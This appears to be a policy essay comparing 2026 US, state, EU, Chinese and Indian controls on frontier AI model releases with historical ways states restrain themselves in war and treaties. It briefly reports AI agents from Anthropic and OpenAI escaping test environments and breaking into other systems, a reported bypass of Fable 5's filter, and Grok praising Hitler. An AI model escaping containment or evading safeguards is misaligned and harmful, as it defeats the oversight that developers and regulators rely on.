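Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The department sends these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concern particular customers, while the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States. Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented.

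The Commerce Department cited both a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this rule covers a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied worldwide. The department also did not explain which military uses Fable 5 made possible.

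A more basic problem is that a customer who uses a hosted model may not receive an export at all. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released to them. Fable's customers send questions and get answers without seeing the model's parameters or source code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

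The government's best answer is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. A customer could acquire some of Fable's abilities this way without stealing its parameters. The Harvard essay does not accept this argument, because engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the rules.

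Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Companies have relied on them since. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

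Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, sooner than most courts could decide even an urgent case. The order's legal weakness therefore did little to reduce its effect. A developer that receives an official letter will usually comply before contesting it, so it suffers the competitive damage before a court rules.

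### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar experience without receiving an order. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model's abilities were comparable to Mythos's. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to limit a model before launch.

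OpenAI agreed. The next day it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the government requested the limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the company had planned an open launch that day. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, so the request delayed general release by 13 days.

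The talks' effect on the model is less clear. Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, noted that Altman did not specify the changes. They could have been stronger filters, adjustments to the model itself or a different launch plan. OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards before the limited release, and had been working with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown. Some of the changes may therefore have come earlier, or might have happened anyway.

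On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" after further tests by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer the testers' questions. A White House official disputed the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This is legally correct, since OpenAI could have launched on June 26 without breaking any known rule. But two weeks earlier, the government had effectively taken a rival's best model off the market.

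In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that companies that ignored the order's voluntary path now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). That warning gives a company good reason to cooperate with the voluntary process even if it expects to win in court.

Neither delay slowed capability research much, as far as anyone outside can tell. OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.6 internally while officials tested it.

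### A secret framework and a public accord

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review process. They finished in early August, but the White House official who confirmed this gave no details about the process, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published the framework.

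De Mooy observed that the GPT-5.6 episode had not settled when the review period starts, when officials can extend it or what happens when it ends. By August, about 100 organisations had early access to models, but no criteria for choosing those organisations had been published. Officials had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it assesses. A company negotiating with the government therefore knows more than outsiders do, but perhaps not enough to predict when it can release its model.

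The secrecy also makes it impossible to tell whether the government has used or changed the framework since August. In September, OpenAI promised that government agencies would test Astra before its release, but this may have been part of the framework or a separate arrangement. Without knowing the original terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra passed under the same conditions a competitor would face.

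On September 29, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each signatory is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure someone fixes the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. A signatory could therefore meet the accord's terms with a lenient auditor.

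The Accord therefore adds no release condition. A company could launch a model before its auditor had finished, or after the auditor had found serious faults. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the agreement as a shift from the government scrutiny Trump ordered in June towards what he called "self-policing". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories accept it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

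It is too early to judge whether the companies have kept their word, but they have set deadlines that outsiders can check. On December 3 they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

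### Licensing without law, or a proportionate response?

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps taken in 2026 together created a licence, though no single step did. Officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can buy it. De Mooy similarly says the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Kessler's warning to Congress supports both accounts.

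Critics worry most about favouritism. The Center imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, with no public rule to appeal to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not mean more national security.

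The argument that the conditions were proportionate starts with what the models can do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks, and that only the best human specialists can compete with it. The source who spoke to Axios said GPT-5.6 had similar abilities. Delays of two or three weeks seem small compared with a wave of attacks on hospitals or banks, and the government could not wait for Congress to write a law. When a committee member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler said that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Despite its objections, the Center accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

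The request to OpenAI fits this defence much better than the order to Anthropic. It came before launch, when delay harms customers least, and OpenAI could keep serving a small group during the tests. The order to Anthropic came after launch, cut off customers without notice and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The reported bypass also seems to have given attackers little they could not get elsewhere. A narrower response, such as a demand to fix the filter within a week, might have achieved almost as much.

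Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The later restriction on OpenAI is evidence against that, since OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. But OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, so the suspicion remains. Commerce sent the order without having other departments review it, and Kessler said the law did not require such a review. A review would have made personal or political motives easier to rule out.

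A real danger can justify a pause without justifying secrecy about the rules. For decades the government has published the limits above which encryption and computer hardware need an export licence, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for models, with a public description of the abilities that trigger a review. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and explain their choice in writing. If the review period ran out, the developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Supporters of a strict approval rule would regard this default as a serious weakness.

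### State laws that require documents

California's SB 53, by contrast, requires companies to publish two kinds of safety document, but no official has to approve them. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These companies must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report on that model. The report summarizes the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and says how far outside evaluators took part.

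The law's remaining duties continue after release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists yearly updates to the framework, quarterly summaries for regulators, and reports of serious incidents. Brookings values this continuing supervision more than a single check at launch. Continuing supervision can catch a danger that appears months after release, though by then the model is already in use.

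California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as a pared-down version of that bill. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise the law's key definitions, but the final text leaves that to the legislature.

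The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The invented developer whose release was worth $50 million a week would make that much in sales in less than four hours, while a 13-day delay like OpenAI's would cost it about $93 million. A company might still comply to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit. But a developer that has already written its framework and tested its model only has to finish a report, so the law is unlikely to delay a launch by more than a few days.

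*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and a large group led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment, judges the law mainly by whether it produces evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and then tries to verify what they claim. A year after Newsom signed the law, several basic choices were still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and the group also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

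Those gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the first year's compliance. Officials can check whether a company has filed its documents, but without independent evaluation they cannot tell whether its safeguards work as described. The federal government caused the two big delays of 2026, and neither depended on SB 53. The law may have affected releases less visibly, for example by making managers reluctant to launch a model whose published risk summary would look bad. Finding out would require internal company records from before and after the law took effect.

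SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that, like SB 1047, would have forbidden some dangerous releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it has no compliance record yet.

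### Europe's powers after release

The European Union does not require approval for frontier models either, but it can do far more than an American state if a developer breaks the rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also agreed to send the European Commission a safety report on each such model, normally before its release, but they do not have to wait for the Commission to accept it.

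For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict the models' access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Losing the European market could cost a company more than the fine, because the loss would continue until the company satisfied the Commission.

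The new powers may soon face their first serious test. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked the two companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

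The companies may have a strong defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the escapes fall under this exemption. The Commission could answer that developers must manage a model's risks throughout its life, and that agents inside another company's computers are no longer part of a private experiment. If the exemption covers the escapes, the Commission could restrict what the companies sell but would have little power over the tests that caused the harm.

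At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, acting under an older law, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. As with Fable 5, officials used a law written for another purpose, and the company changed the product to return it to the market.

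Uncertainty about regulation can also be enough to keep a model out of Europe. In 2024, Meta blamed unpredictable regulation when it withheld image-interpreting versions of its Llama models from European developers, though no authority had ordered it to. It released the same models elsewhere without any extra safeguards.

### Permission in China and India

China comes closest to requiring approval before release, although its rules began as a form of registration. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. In practice, officials test the service and can withhold registration until its answers satisfy them, so a company without a registration number cannot safely launch. Loesel fears the United States might repeat this change from registration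 to licensing.

Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until August 31, after regulators had cleared the first group of services. Only some users had access during those five and a half months. Several competitors opened their chatbots on the same day as Baidu, which suggests that regulatory approval determined the date. Regulators may not have caused all of the delay, however, because Baidu was still improving the product and the final rules had taken effect only two weeks before the launch.

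The Chinese process also alters models. Under technical guidance from 2024, a developer should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of answers are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Supporters of approval in the West still lack comparable numerical standards for catastrophic risks. China can set such standards partly because much of its testing concerns forbidden content, including political speech, and an official can judge an answer by reading it. Nobody can tell by reading a model's answers whether it would escape control.

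The registration rules apply only to services for the Chinese public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without registering. The government therefore has more control over what citizens can ask a chatbot than over what a developer does with a powerful model before launch.

On March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Almost any language model could fit that description. The government had not built a system for granting permission, and the advisory's legal force was unclear. Start-ups and investors objected, and a minister soon said the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups.

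On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked companies to label unreliable models. The requirement had lasted only two weeks, too short a time to have much effect on what companies released. The ministry had published no criteria for granting permission and no timetable for decisions, so companies that wanted to comply would not have known what to prepare or how long to wait.

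## How staged approval and required preparation restrain states

Governments also put conditions on themselves. Some need several approvals before they can send troops abroad. Others have promised to wait months before going to war, or have given up equipment that would let them build a nuclear weapon quickly. They do this partly because a state's promise alone is hard to believe. No higher authority can force a state to keep its word, and a government planning an attack has as much reason to promise peace as a peaceful one. Even an honest government may be replaced by a less honest one.

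### Tied hands and sunk costs

During the Cold War, the United States had to convince allies and enemies that it would fight for distant countries. The political scientist Dan Reiter traces one solution to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a state can make breaking its promise impossible or very damaging to itself.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of making a commitment costly. Leaders tie their hands when they expose themselves to a harm that they will suffer only if they later back down, such as the anger of voters who heard them make a threat. They sink costs when they accept a loss now, whatever happens afterwards, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

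Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that voters often impose such costs. They argue that people care about their country's honour whether or not a leader has made an explicit threat. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of cost. A state will pay the first kind later in any case, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. It pays the second kind now but can recover it by keeping its word. In his experiments, low costs made a signal more believable only if they were recoverable.

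Fearon was writing about threats, but most of the procedures below are promises of restraint. A sacrifice made up front is weaker evidence for a promise of peace than for a threat. Suppose a peaceful state would gain 10 from being trusted, and a state planning an attack would gain 6 from lulling its victim. Only the peaceful state would give up 8 to be believed. But if a surprise attack were worth 15, the attacker would give up 8 too. To distinguish the two states, the sacrifice would then have to hurt an attacker more than a peaceful state, as scrapping the tanks needed for an invasion would.

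### Ireland's triple lock

Ireland uses staged approval for sending soldiers abroad. Under its "triple lock", the government, the Dáil (the lower house of parliament) and the United Nations must all approve before more than 12 troops can join an international force.

In 2003 Ireland stayed out of the European Union's first military mission, in Macedonia, because the mission lacked the UN authorisation that Irish law required. Ministers have often cited this as a case where the lock stopped a deployment. If they are right, the lock restrained Ireland in the full sense, because Ireland would otherwise have sent troops, though to a peacekeeping mission rather than a war.

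The lock ties the government's hands, because acting without the UN would require it to break the law or change it in public, but it involves almost no sunk costs. Politicians made the lock harder to abandon by promising to keep it. According to The Irish Times' *Opposition TDs call for referendum on proposed scrapping of triple lock* (2026), an opposition member said that many voters had switched to supporting the EU's Nice and Lisbon treaties because of commitments to keep the lock.

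Those promises may not save the triple lock. The UN Security Council has established no new mission since 2014, and the government objects that the Council's permanent members, including Russia and China, can veto Irish peacekeeping. In October 2026 the Dáil voted 79 to 71 to advance a bill that would remove the UN condition (The Irish Times, *Triple lock Bill passes Dáil vote amid Opposition anger*, 2026). The cabinet alone could then approve missions of fewer than 50 people, while larger ones would still need a Dáil vote.

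Ten members of Fianna Fáil, a governing party, wanted to require approval from the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Journal's *McEntee rejects Fianna Fáil rebels' Triple Lock 2.0* reports that the defence minister, Helen McEntee, refused any requirement that would take the final decision away from Ireland. She offered instead to have the government "have regard to" Assembly resolutions, which means it would consult the Assembly without needing its approval. According to The Irish Times' *UN mandate will still be needed for Irish troops to be sent* (2026), she also agreed to state in the bill that peace enforcement missions still need a UN mandate, so the requirement would remain for the missions most likely to involve fighting.

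The cabinet approved the outline of the change in March 2025, so foreign governments have had 21 months' notice. Opponents have used the time to campaign for a referendum and win concessions. A parliamentary committee also recommended an independent legal review before each mission and a fresh Dáil vote within 12 months. But the Dáil needs only a simple majority to remove a condition it imposed on itself, and in October the government had a majority of eight.

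### Do domestic limits prevent disputes?

Testing whether approval rules make states more peaceful in general requires comparing countries. In *Public, Legislative, and Executive Constraints on the Democratic Initiation of Conflict*, Reiter and Erik Tillman (2002) compared democracies using records of disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. They tested whether democracies started fewer disputes when the public, the legislature or other parts of the executive could do more to hold leaders back. Democracies where a larger share of the population took part in elections started fewer disputes. There was weaker evidence that formal checks on leaders made a difference.

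These results do not prove that voting causes peace, because countries choose their institutions, and a peaceful public might both vote more and demand more checks. Other research suggests that checks can make disputes more likely. In *Democracy and Diversion*, Brulé and Williams (2009) studied industrialised democracies from 1950 to 1997. They found that when the economy was doing badly, leaders with weak control of their legislatures were more likely to start disputes, which they attribute to the difficulty of passing economic remedies at home.

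The effect probably depends on what the legislature can block. *When Democracies Make War*, a thesis on Italy, Denmark, Portugal and South Korea during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, found that parliamentary votes on deployments were among the strongest limits on leaders. Such a vote can stop a deployment, whereas a legislature that blocks a leader's economic plans may leave the leader finding it easier to act on foreign policy. The thesis also counted coalition cabinets as a strong limit. But *Are Some Democracies More Dangerous Than Others*, a dissertation on 29 post-war democracies, found that large coalitions combined with weak legislative opposition made it easier to start conflicts. More potential objectors are therefore not enough if they all agree with the leader or prefer to stay in office.

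### Waiting before a war

In 1913 and 1914 the American secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, negotiated about 30 treaties that would delay wars without forbidding them. If diplomacy failed, the two countries would submit their dispute to a five-member commission, which had a year to report. Neither could start fighting until the commission reported, but afterwards each was free to do as it liked.

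During that year each country could negotiate, look for allies or arm itself. Bryan had wanted to ban military build-ups during an investigation, but most of the treaties did not include the ban. The treaties restrained countries because one that attacked before the year ended would openly break its word, but they set no penalty and required no payment in advance.

No commission under the Bryan treaties ever investigated a dispute that threatened war, so it is hard to say whether the restraint held. In the best-known case, in the early 1990s, a commission under the US treaty with Chile settled compensation for a 1976 car bombing in Washington. Germany never signed a Bryan treaty, and the United States went to war with it in 1917. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Germany's chief delegate had objected to compulsory arbitration because Germany could mobilise faster than its rivals, and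 delay would let them catch up. Germany therefore had good reason not to promise to wait, since it had the most to lose from delay.

After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations required all members to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council. They could not go to war until three months after the ruling or report. The other members were supposed to cut off trade with any country that broke this rule, so the Covenant restrained states more than Bryan's treaties did.

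The League had some success with weak countries. When Greek troops entered Bulgaria after a border shooting in October 1925, the Council told both sides to stop. Greece withdrew within days and later paid compensation.

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia was a harder test. After Italian and Ethiopian troops clashed at Wal Wal in December 1934, Italy spent much of 1935 shipping an army to its neighbouring colonies through the Suez Canal, where British officials could count the ships. Arbitrators ruled on the clash on September 3, and Italy invaded on October 3, two months before the League's waiting period ended. League members imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Britain kept the canal open. Italy captured the Ethiopian capital the following May. The roughly ten months between the clash and the invasion gave other countries warning but also gave Italy time to prepare.

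### Keeping the bomb at a distance

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave after giving three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. Because leaving is legal, the notice requirement restrains them only weakly, and it doesn't require them to spend anything in advance. It is meant to give other governments time to react.

North Korea gave notice on March 12, 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council urged it to reconsider, the United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect. The following year it agreed to freeze plutonium production, and the freeze lasted about eight years. The notice period gave diplomats time, but North Korea accepted the freeze because it got fuel oil and the promise of new reactors in return.

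In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice a decade earlier. The UN Security Council did not punish it at the time, and in October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

Three months' notice does little good if a country could make enough material for a bomb in less time. Before the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, American officials estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal aimed to lengthen this to at least a year. Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. International inspectors monitored what remained.

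Suppose inspectors would need one month to notice that Iran was rushing to build a bomb, and other governments would need six more to agree on a response and carry it out. Their response would come four months too late if Iran needed three months to finish, but with five months to spare if it needed twelve.

Iran sank costs by dismantling equipment, and it tied its hands by accepting that sanctions would return if it cheated. But the deal's main effect was that, with fewer centrifuges, Iran would have taken longer to build a bomb even if its leaders had already chosen to. This effect fits neither of Fearon's categories, because both concern what a government will choose to do.

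The deal restrained Iran for about three and a half years. Inspectors reported that Iran was respecting the main limits, even for a year after the United States left the deal in May 2018. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded them step by step, and by 2023 an American official estimated that it could produce enough material for a bomb in about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Iran had been expanding its enrichment before the negotiations and expanded it again after the deal broke down, which is good evidence that the deal changed its behaviour.

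### An army that needs its reserves

After the Vietnam War, the United States Army moved many of the supply, transport and medical units that a large force needs into the reserves. President Lyndon Johnson had avoided a large reserve call-up for Vietnam and relied heavily on conscripts. According to a popular account, General Creighton Abrams, the army's chief of staff from 1972 to 1974, wanted to ensure that any president fighting another large war would have to call up part-time soldiers from across the country, and would therefore have to win public support.

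Historians disagree about whether Abrams meant to restrain presidents. His biographer, Lewis Sorley, says he did, but Conrad Crane and Gian Gentile find little evidence of it from the time. Abrams was also trying to create more divisions without more full-time soldiers, and using reservists was a cheap way to do it.

Whatever Abrams intended, a call-up is hard to hide. Families and employers lose people for months, and Congress and foreign governments can watch the army prepare. But in 1976 Congress let presidents call up to 50,000 reservists without declaring an emergency, and by 1986 it had raised the limit to 200,000. Presidents used large numbers of reservists in the wars against Iraq that began in 1991 and 2003, so the arrangement prevented neither war. It may have discouraged presidents from starting other wars they considered, but nobody has shown that it did.

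The arrangement fits Fearon's distinction awkwardly, because a president suffers politically for going ahead rather than for backing down. Accepting that damage makes the president's threats more believable. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) explains that mobilisation sinks costs, because a state pays for it whatever happens, and also ties hands, because it improves the state's chance of winning a war. A slow, public call-up could therefore discourage a president from starting a confrontation but make one harder to stop once it has begun.

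### Do treaties constrain states or select them?

Germany's absence from the Bryan treaties shows why a good compliance record can mislead. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states often comply with treaties because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

Political scientists have studied this problem closely in the case of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for things like imports and interest. Fund members can choose whether to accept it, but they cannot formally withdraw their acceptance. A government short of foreign currency may still be tempted to restrict payments.

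In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) used yearly records for 133 countries to estimate how likely a country was to restrict payments. After allowing for economic growth, currency reserves and other conditions, the estimate was 87% for a country that had not accepted the article and 69% for one that had. The Fund rarely punished violations, and countries that borrowed from it were more likely to have restrictions. Simmons therefore attributed compliance to governments' fear of losing their reputation with investors and traders.

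Countries choose whether to sign, which makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate. Suppose 50 governments favour open payments and restrict them 20% of the time, while 50 others do not and restrict them 80% of the time. If only the first group signs, signatories will restrict payments 60 percentage points less often, even if the treaty has no effect. In the real data, from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26% of yearly observations and other countries in 76%.

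von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, noticed that much of the change came before countries signed. In the years leading up to signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. This was no accident, because the Fund usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

Economic statistics cannot fully capture a government's determination to keep payments open. Von Stein therefore used two linked equations for whether a country signs and whether it restricts payments, and estimated how closely the unmeasured influences on the two decisions were related. Among signatories, the unmeasured influences that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict payments. Once she allowed for this, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. She concluded that the article worked mainly as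 a screen, because the effort needed to qualify kept out governments that did not intend to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both. A government that intends to comply may still be tempted to cheat in a crisis, and having signed gives it a reason not to. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model almost perfectly identified the countries that had already signed, so the model had no reliable solution. When they removed the correction for selection but kept her other choices, the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between her results and the original ones therefore came from those other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country last had restrictions.

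For their own estimate, they matched each signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar economy, the same recent record of restrictions, and similar signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system.

| Study | How it deals with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Allows for measured economic conditions | Up to 27 points, two years after the last restriction; about 2 points after five years |
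| von Stein | Also models unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 points in the first year without restrictions; almost none later |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Compares matched countries | 18 points in the year of signing; 24 points the year after |

The matched estimate for the year after signing has a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points. Simmons and Hopkins could find good matches for only 42 to 47 of 66 signatories, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured. Von Stein tries to remove them, but only by assuming what form they take. In a later review, Simmons called the available methods "highly imperfect".

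Article VIII probably both screened countries and constrained them for a few years, though how much it constrained them is unsettled. Screening can also change behaviour, since a government that lifts its restrictions in order to qualify is responding to the treaty before signing it. Neither study can show how many of the early changes happened for that reason. The results may not apply to treaties about war, because investors can punish a currency restriction within days, while allies may take months to agree on a response to an invasion.

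### When delay restrains

Delay restrains a state if it takes away an advantage the state would have gained by moving fast. In 1899, Germany's delegate saw that a waiting period would eliminate his country's head start. In 1935, Italy gave up much less by waiting, because it needed most of the year to get its army to Africa.

Other countries must also be able to use the delay. They have to notice the preparations early and have a response that they are willing to carry out and can complete in the time left. In the Iranian example, the delay was 12 months, and other countries needed one month to notice the preparations and six to respond, which left a margin of five months. Cutting the response from six months to three would widen that margin as much as extending the delay by three months. Governments that agree on a response in advance can act faster, so they need less warning.

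A legal delay is easier to escape than a physical one. North Korea avoided its notice period by reinterpreting the rule, but a country that has scrapped its centrifuges must build new ones however it interprets the law. It will still rebuild them eventually if it stops getting what it was promised in return.

Slow preparation can also make war more likely. It restrains two rivals only if neither expects to lose by letting the other get ready. In 1914 Russia's army needed weeks longer than Germany's to mobilise, and Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready. Once Russia began to mobilise, each day of waiting made Germany's plan less likely to work, so its generals pressed for war at once.

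## Where the comparison with states fails for firms and software

Germany could see Russia mobilising in 1914 because moving an army took weeks and filled the railways. Training a large AI model is similarly slow and hard to hide, but releasing the finished model is quick. The developer can offer it to customers from servers that are already running, or publish its parameters by uploading files.

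### Warning and time to react

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator needs four weeks to test a model and two more to decide on a response and enforce it.

| What the developer does | Warning before release | Result of a six-week response |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a 16-week training run on the day it starts, then releases the model at the end | 16 weeks | 10 weeks to spare |
| Gives four weeks' notice of a release | 4 weeks | 2 weeks late |
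| Releases the model without notice | None | 6 weeks late |

The regulator has extra time only if the company announces the start of training. Even those ten weeks are less useful than they seem, because testers would have to work on an unfinished model and later training could add abilities they never saw.

Other governments could use a warning about Iran's nuclear programme to stop it, but a rival AI company is more likely to use a warning to get ahead. American frontier developers have to worry about Chinese competitors as well as one another. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks the Chinese developers are rarely more than six to twelve months behind. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Regulators and the owners of vulnerable software need the extra time most, but they can use it only if someone tells them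 what is coming.

### Reviewers and rules inside a company

Ireland's triple lock requires approval from the UN Security Council, whose members no Irish minister can fire. In an AI company, the people who review a model usually work for the executive who wants to launch it. Outside testers are more independent, but they can only give an opinion. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Under the triple lock, Ireland cannot send troops abroad while the Security Council is undecided.

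OpenAI does have one reviewer with formal power over its managers, the safety committee of its nonprofit foundation. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own thresholds. This comes closer to the triple lock than anything in a published safety framework. But the foundation owned about a quarter of the company, and most of its directors also sat on the company's board, so the committee was not fully independent.

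Companies can also rewrite their conditions faster than states can. Ireland's government has spent 21 months trying to remove the UN condition, through votes and public arguments. A company's managers can change a safety framework in an afternoon if its board agrees. California's SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a significant change to publish the new text and the reasons for the change, so the public may learn of a weaker rule after the company has released a model under it. A country must give notice before it leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lawmakers could similarly require notice first by making a weaker framework take effect only 60 days after publication, and never for a model already in training.

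### Is the approved model still the one in use?

A hosted AI product is harder to inspect than a set of centrifuges, which an inspector can count one month and recount the next. The product's behaviour depends on the parameters, the standing instructions that the company gives the model, the filters around it, the tools it can use and how much computation it spends on each answer, and the company can change any of these overnight.

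In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. The company blamed an update to code outside the underlying model, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. A regulator that had approved Grok's parameters would have found them unchanged.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on March 4, 2026, with only a notice inside the product, and kept it there until April 7. A director at the chipmaker AMD examined 6,852 sessions and found that the typical length of the model's visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. Users complained about quality rather than danger, but safety tests at one level of effort may not apply to a model running at another, and a company could just as easily raise the level.

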